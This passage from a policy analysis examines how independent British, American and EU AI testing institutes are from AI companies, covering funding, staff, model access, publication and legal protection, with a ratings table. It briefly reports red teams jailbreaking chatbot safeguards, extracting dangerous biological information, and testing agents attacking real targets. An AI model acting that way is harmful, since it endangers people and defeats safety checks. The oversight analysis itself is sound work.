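CAISSI could settle most of the doubts itself. It could compare how Meta's models rank on DualChem with how they rank on chemistry tests from groups that Meta doesn't partly own. If they ranked much higher on DualChem for no clear reason, that would deserve investigation. CAISSI could also have experts without ties to Scale write some of the questions and re-mark a sample of answers. Relying on SecureBio for biology would not avoid the general problem, since SecureBio also has AI companies as customers. However, two testers with different customers are less likely to share the same bias.

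### Access, subjects and publication

A company that dislikes a finding by AISI or CAISSI can send its next model late, in a version that is harder to test, or not at all. That possibility could influence the institutes even if no company ever made the threat. The known gaps in AISI's access don't show that any company has retaliated in this way. When several new models failed to reach AISI in September 2026, for example, the reported reason was a request from the White House. A legal right of access would remove the threat, as it has for models on the European market. Until Britain or the United States has such a right, the institutes could publish the dates on which they requested and received each model. A company would then find it harder to delay quietly if its competitors looked more cooperative.

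The companies' influence over what gets tested is less obvious. Irving explains that AISI can concentrate on breaking defences where developers agree on the details of a threat and have already installed protections, and gives biological misuse as an example. This is a sensible use of scarce testers because they have real defences to attack, but it also means that the companies' view of a threat partly determines the work. If every developer designs its safeguards to stop a lone novice, testers may spend little time on the threat from trained teams. Intelligence agencies can correct this by telling AISI which attackers worry them. The institute could also reserve part of each year's testing for risks that no company has asked it to examine.

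The main conflict over publishing test findings is between keeping them confidential and making them useful. Companies have a legitimate reason to hide how their filters work, but confidentiality can also protect them from embarrassment. AISI and CAISI could ask for the same terms as METR, whose conclusions Anthropic cannot block. Neither institute has published its full agreements with developers, so outsiders can't tell whether they already have such terms.

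### Whether closeness has softened the findings

There is a good argument for close relations with companies, which is that a hostile tester would probably receive fewer unreleased models and less help in understanding them. It would also find it harder to hire people who know how such models work. When AISI finds a weakness, its testers can speak to the engineers who can repair it. Davies, the head of its red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised this kind of voluntary work with the British and American institutes in October 2025, as Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, even though the tests had found faults in their products.

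AISI's published record suggests that closeness to the companies has not made it timid. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. About three months after OpenAI made a grant to the Alignment Project, AISI's testers told reporters that they had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. When AISI reported that its own agents had attacked real targets, it attributed nearly all the attacks to a model from Anthropic, another backer of the fund. AISI would have had an easy excuse to leave the names out, since much of the fault was its own.

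This is good evidence against crude favouritism, but jailbreaks are an easy test of independence. A company usually benefits from learning about a flaw it can fix, and the flaw causes little embarrassment when every rival has similar ones. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would hurt the company far more. AISI says it will not make release decisions, so it has rarely had to choose between a company's launch and the public's safety.

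There is also less evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI publishes its biological jailbreak times without company names, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated donors' models more leniently. The New York Times watched the red team obtain dangerous biological information from a chatbot and agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. That was a responsible choice, and it also spared the company considerable embarrassment.

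An auditor with security clearance could test for favouritism without publishing anything sensitive. AISI would record in advance how many hours it planned to spend attacking each model, and the auditor would check whether the testers stopped early on some companies' products. Experts could mark a sample of biological answers without knowing which model produced them. The auditor could then compare donors with non-donors. With only a handful of leading companies, the comparison would detect only large differences, though these would matter most.

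### Independence from ministers and the law

Ministers can still steer an institute that is free of company influence. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, according to the AI Security Institute, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Those links expose the institute to a government that wants AI investment and would rather not upset investors. A company that could not persuade AISI's scientists could still lobby the ministers who set the institute's budget. Labour ministers have reportedly met Silicon Valley firms more than 200 times in less than two years, according to Bicer, although neither meetings nor donations prove influence.

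Parliament is an alternative check on AISI, but the institute has been slow to respond to it. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, and had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The institute had just changed its director, so the delay may have been mere disorganisation. A statute could require AISI to appear before Parliament each year, and could give its director a fixed term and a duty to report serious findings. It would also protect the institute from companies, because they would have to persuade Parliament, not just a minister, to change the rules.

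The EU AI Office has the firmest legal position, though it is part of the Commission and not independent of it. Under the AI Act, outside experts it appoints to evaluate a model must be independent of AI providers. EU staff rules require officials to tell their former institution about new jobs for two years after they leave, and generally bar senior officials from lobbying former colleagues for the first year. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, still objected that AI developers could attend special workshops with the drafters of the code of practice, while other groups had fewer opportunities to contribute. The final code nevertheless requires its signatories to assess biological risk, which they might have preferred to leave voluntary.

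The ratings below cover only independence from companies. "Strong" means companies have little control over the part being rated, and "weak" means companies or political change could easily undermine it. The ratings describe how exposed each body is to influence, not whether it is biased.

| Part | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Strong: taxpayers fund testing, and company money goes to a separate research fund | Strong: Congress provides the budget, though a small one | Strong: the EU budget pays | Weak: companies may supply two-thirds, largely in credits for their own models |
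| Staff | Partial: many recruits from companies and a large pay gap, but strict published terms for the chair | Partial: its first director later joined Anthropic, but federal conflict law applies | Partial: EU rules cover job moves, but it recruits from the same small pool | Unclear: no published conflict rules yet |
| Access | Weak: companies can refuse or delay | Weak: agreements are voluntary | Strong after release, weak before it | Weak: donors control the models it plans to use |
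| Choice of tests | Partial: sets its own agenda, but depends on the models and versions it receives | Partial: chose DualChem's subject, but a firm part-owned by Meta built the test | Strong: can start its own evaluation on grounds set by law | Unclear: not a tester, and credits may shape its research |
| Publication | Partial: names companies in cyber reports but not in its biological results | Weak: little published on biology, though the known block came from the government | Unclear: its enforcement powers date only from August 2026 | Unclear: the terms of the company contributions are not public |
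| Legal protection | Weak: no statute | Weak: no statute | Strong: the AI Act sets its powers | Partial: a separate non-profit, but with no statute and a continuing need for donors |
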